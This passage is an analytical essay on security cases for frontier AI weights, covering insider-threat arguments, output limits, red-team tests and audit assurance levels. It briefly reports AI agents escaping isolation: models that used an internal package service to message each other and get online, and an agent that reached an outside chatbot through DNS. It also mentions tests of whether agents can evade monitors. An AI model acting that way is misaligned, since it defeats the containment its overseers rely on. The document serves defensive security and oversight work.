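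METR lists reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage by AI models and on automated research among its earlier work for the company. The closest this work came to security was an exercise that ended in March 2026, in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The exercise tested whether an AI agent could escape notice. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

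The two subjects overlap because, to escape, a model would have to copy out its own weights. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that could block a misaligned model. An evaluator reviewing that chapter has reason to ask about limits on outgoing data, which also slow human thieves. But an evaluator focused on what a model might do has less reason to ask about bribery, burglary or a contractor's laptop.

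OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to study models' behaviour and inner workings. None of the four mainly tests companies' defences against intruders. Unless the agreed scopes include weight security, OpenAI could receive four favourable assessments without anyone having tried to steal its model weights.

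The term "red-teaming" needs checking because it can refer to tests of a model's safeguards rather than the security of its weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming" on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build a system that finds jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of people in Anthropic's reward programme. The system attacks the filters against chemical and biological weapons, so even a perfect score would be no evidence that the weights are secure.

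Embedded evaluators could also add slightly to the risk. If they have access to systems that process the weights, they become the sort of insider that ASL-3 does not cover, and each is another person a spy could approach. A developer can avoid most of this risk by giving them documents, logs and test results but not access to the weights. They would need the red team's full report far more than a login to judge whether a syndicate would fail.

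## Arguing from controls and tests to resistance

A developer can have an audit report on its controls, a measured limit on outgoing data and red-team results without having shown whether a particular attacker could steal its weights. A security case is a written argument that connects such evidence to a claim about the system. It divides that claim into smaller ones and, for each one, gives the evidence, the assumptions, and the doubts that would defeat the claim if true.

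### Where the method comes from

Security cases are modelled on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began to require one for each offshore oil installation after the Piper Alpha platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator must explain to the regulator why its own installation is safe enough, and can no longer just follow general rules.

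*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers, saying that they should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI models as for aircraft or nuclear plants.

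In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company uses such arguments as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI's arguments are mainly about what a model might do, not about thieves, but they also depend on keeping data inside a closed environment. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how such an argument can fail. In July, OpenAI's models were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but they could all write to an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for each other and to get online. In September, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through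 DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers. Both times, the claim that "this environment has no route to the internet" would have been false, because a routine service provided one.

The September incident also shows why a case has to state exactly what its evidence covers. Monitoring software detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job for another two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A test of how quickly output stops after an order would not measure how long people take to decide to give one.

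A security case is harder to write than a safety case in one respect, because it deals with attackers who look for the weakest step in the argument rather than with unintentional failures such as a corroded pipe.

### A claim about one employee

Suppose a fictional developer wants to show that "an employee with ordinary research access cannot copy the weights within a year". It first has to define its terms:

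- "Ordinary research access" means that the employee can query the model and run approved experiments through an interface. He can't administer servers, change the code that guards the weights or enter the data centre.
- "Copy the weights" means taking out 100 GB, the effective size of the developer's 1 TB model.
- "Cannot" applies to an employee who acts alone and uses only his own account.

The argument has three premises. Every copy of the weights is behind the interface, researchers can reach the copies only through the interface, and the interface lets out at most 1 GB a month for each account. If all three are true, the employee can take no more than 12 GB in a year, however skilled he is. The developer needs separate evidence for each premise and someone to check the argument for mistakes.

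| What has to be true | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy is behind the interface | An inventory of 14 copies and a monthly search for others. Auditors hid 30 dummy files on various machines, and the search found all of them | A copy the search can't reach, such as one on a drive in a drawer |
| Researchers could reach the copies only through the interface, all year | A program compared every change to permissions over 12 months with its approval | An approved change that gave someone too much access, or a software flaw that bypasses permissions |
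| One account can take out at most 1 GB a month | Auditors sent data through the interface as fast as it would go and measured what got out | Another route out, such as DNS, or a way to raise the limit |
| The developer hasn't overlooked a way round all this | A white-box insider test | Testers who lacked skill or time, or a later change to the system |

The inventory is probably the weakest part. After finding all 30 dummy files, the auditors can be 95 per cent confident only that the search misses fewer than about one file in ten. If researchers leave five stray copies a year and the search has a 10 per cent chance of missing each, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one stays hidden.

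In the insider test, three experienced testers get a researcher's login, the source code, network plans and a list of alarms that staff tend to ignore. Their target is a file of random numbers with the same size and protection as the weights. They succeed if they find a copy outside the interface or get more than the permitted 1 GB a month out by any route, because either would disprove a premise. They don't have to take 100 GB, so an eight-week test can provide evidence for a claim about a whole year.

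Suppose the testers get past the limit in the fifth week by using a package service like the one at OpenAI. The developer closes that route, and the testers spend two more weeks trying again without success. The case is now stronger, but the developer should report the episode in it, since its engineers had missed one route and may have missed others.

"White-box" here means that the testers know how the system works. In the evaluation of AI models, the term can also mean full access to a model, including its weights and training data, as it does in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). An evaluator with that access would already have the weights that a thief would be trying to steal, so a report should explain which kind of access the testers had.

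If the auditor thinks each of the three premises has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 15 per cent, whether or not the premises are independent. The auditor can therefore be at least 85 per cent confident that the claim is true. The claim may be more likely than that, because even if a premise were false, an employee would still have to find and use the flaw.

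The definitions don't cover some thefts. Nine colluding researchers would have enough combined quota to take 100 GB in a year. The claim would also be false if someone learned to compress the model a hundredfold, because the useful part would then be only 10 GB.

### The same argument without the output limit

If the developer had no output limit, an employee who found a way past the interface could copy all the weights in an afternoon. The auditor could still write that no researcher had permission to read the weights directly during the past year, and that testers found one way to read them anyway, which the developer has since closed. But the auditor would have to drop "cannot" and "within a year", because an employee has 52 weeks to look for a flaw while the testers had ten, and one team's failure to find another flaw is weak evidence that none exists.

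Removing other evidence would weaken the claim in different ways:

- Without the inventory, the auditor could say only that the employee can't copy the weights from the 14 listed places.
- Without the year's record of permissions, the claim about access would hold only for the day of the inspection.
- Without the insider test, the arithmetic would be the same, but nobody would have tried to find a mistake in it.

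A developer can use the same exercise to decide what to pay for. If its customers worry mainly about forgotten copies of the weights, for example, a better search for those copies may be worth more than another month of insider testing.

### The same claim for a top-priority state operation

If the attacker is an OC5 operation with 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion, rather than the employee, most of the evidence no longer supports the claim.

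The monthly search relies on each machine to report its files accurately. An attacker who controls a machine can hide a copy, and finding 30 dummy files that nobody tried to disguise doesn't show that the search would find it. The record of permissions may also fail to reveal an attack, since attackers may be able to alter it or may work through an administrator whose access the developer properly approved.

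The output limit holds up best, because it restricts a spy as much as anyone else. But to keep a spy from sending out the weights within a year, this developer would have to set the limit below about 8 GB a month, far stricter than RAND's example for SL5. It would also have to show that the device enforcing the limit is genuine and that nobody can carry a drive out of the building. It could take sample devices apart, buy from several suppliers and search people at the door. These measures would not rule out tampering by experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, because inspectors may not know what to look for.

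No private team can run a test on this scale, so the developer also has nothing to put in place of the insider test.

The developer could still correctly claim that if every copy is inside the isolated network, the limiting device is genuine and nobody carries data out, then no attacker, from amateurs to OC5, can take more than 96 GB a year. But the developer lacks evidence that these conditions hold against OC5.

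### How hard the auditor looked

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a case after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show this difference. The table shows what each level involves. Its dates are estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume large investments.

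| Level | Length | Access | What auditors can't rule out | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also samples of logs, safety cases, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
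| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, tests that take hardware apart | Completely new tricks; compromised hardware suppliers; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools | Possibly late 2027 |

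These assurance levels describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, whereas RAND's security levels describe how well a system is protected. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

An AAL-1 audit would add little to the case about the employee because it relies mostly on querying a model, which shows what the model can do but not who can copy it. The auditor needs permission records, logs and interviews, which become available at AAL-2. At that level, auditors check most or all of the company's safety case but assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

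For the OC5 case the developer would need AAL-4, which is meant for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Even at that level, auditors can't rule out compromised hardware suppliers, among other things, and this is one of the conditions for which the developer lacked evidence.

Brundage and colleagues also explain why an accurate finding about one part of a company can mislead. One error they describe is "safe components, unsafe assembly", which is the problem attack chains create. Another is a mismatch of boundaries, in which a company protects its public service well but leaves its stored weights comparatively exposed. They therefore recommend auditing the whole company and call for work on an "organizational safety and security case" that would combine the evidence.

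They also say that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Under this rule, if the fictional developer won't let anyone see its permission records, the auditor should count the premise that relies on them as unsupported instead of leaving it out of the report.

### Who could supply the missing evidence

Much of the evidence about the employee has to come from the developer, because only its staff can list the copies and keep the logs. Outside firms can plant the dummy files and run the insider test. Brundage and colleagues note that penetration testing is a more established business than other kinds of AI auditing. They want the lead auditor to see the testers' findings even if the developer hired the testers separately, so that nothing is missed because the work is split between two contracts.

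Evidence about states is much scarcer outside government. Red teams from intelligence agencies could test assumptions that a private firm would not think to question. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend a centre, established through the US Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and national security agencies would share information about threats. An agency could use it to warn a developer that a state had learned to tamper with a certain network device. The developer would then learn that one of its assumptions was false without first having its weights stolen.

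But an agency's findings would be hard to use in a public argument. The agency might tell the developer about a flaw but forbid it to tell anyone else. It might also prefer to keep quiet about a flaw that its own spies use abroad. An auditor with a security clearance could read the agency's report and state publicly whether it supports the claim. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement, and possibly clearances, partly for this reason.

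Publishing the case could help a thief, because the column of doubts that a critical reader most wants to see also lists places to attack. If the developer admits that its search can't find drives in drawers, a dishonest employee learns where to keep a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest a redacted version for the public and a full one for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators.

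The developer can usually publish the claim, the dates, the testers' starting access and the result without revealing much that would help an attacker. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. After a theft, investigators could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten the assumptions.

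Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of using outside reviewers, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists. They recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. To check the claim about the employee, an auditor needs logs, settings and a decoy file, but not the weights.

### Objections

People may write a case to confirm a conclusion they have already chosen. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI developer that has never discovered a theft could easily assume its weights are secure for the same kind of reason.

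A developer can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what result would refute each premise, and by paying a separate team to try to refute as many as it can. It also matters who judges the result. 日本時事新聞 reports that at OpenAI, an internal safety group may check decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both belong to the organisation that wants to train and release the model, so an outsider could reasonably ask for an independent reviewer as well.

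Cases also depend on the reviewer's skill. A novice can confirm that an approval rule exists, but may not think to ask whether data could leave through DNS. A checklist has the same weakness when an item calls for judgement, such as "effective honeypots", though the reader may not notice. With a written argument, two reviewers who disagree can at least find the step where they differ. A regulator could also measure reviewers' skill by giving them a case with deliberate errors and counting how many they find.

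Cost is a more serious objection. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two higher levels several million dollars a year. Chandola put the audit services in an ordinary compliance certification at a few hundred thousand dollars. A leading developer can afford the difference, but there may not be enough skilled reviewers to check every claim that someone wants checked.

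Developers can limit the expense by writing cases only for the few claims that matter most and using checklists for the rest. They can also reuse evidence. If the fictional developer replaces its interface, it has to measure the output limit again and repeat the insider test, but it may be able to reuse the results of its search for stray copies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true, which would also show the developer which parts to redo.

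### Wording an auditor's finding

Auditors should state in each finding what they did, when, and with what access. One of the sample conclusions in *Frontier AI Auditing* begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", which makes clear that it applies only to that evaluation. "The developer meets SL3" is ambiguous because it includes none of these details.

The table gives model wordings for the fictional developer. Each describes a different kind of evidence, so a good report might include all five.

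| Finding | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Controls observed | "On 3 March we inspected the interface to the weights and confirmed that it was in use for all 14 copies on the developer's list. We did not assess whether it had worked before that date." |
| Controls operated | "We compared every recorded change to researchers' permissions from 1 January to 31 December with its approval. All had approval. We did not assess whether each approval was wise." |
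| Limit measured | "On 14 October we could not get more than 1 GB a month out through one researcher's account. We did not measure other routes." |
| Claim supported, with assumptions | "If the list of copies is complete and there is no other route out, one researcher acting alone cannot take 100 GB within a year. We found no evidence against either assumption, but the search for copies may miss up to one in ten." |
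| Resisted this test under these conditions | "Three testers with a researcher's login and the source code exceeded the output limit once in eight weeks. After the developer closed that route, they tried for two more weeks and did not exceed it again. They did not attempt bribery, collusion or physical entry. This finding lapses if the developer changes the interface or the network around it." |
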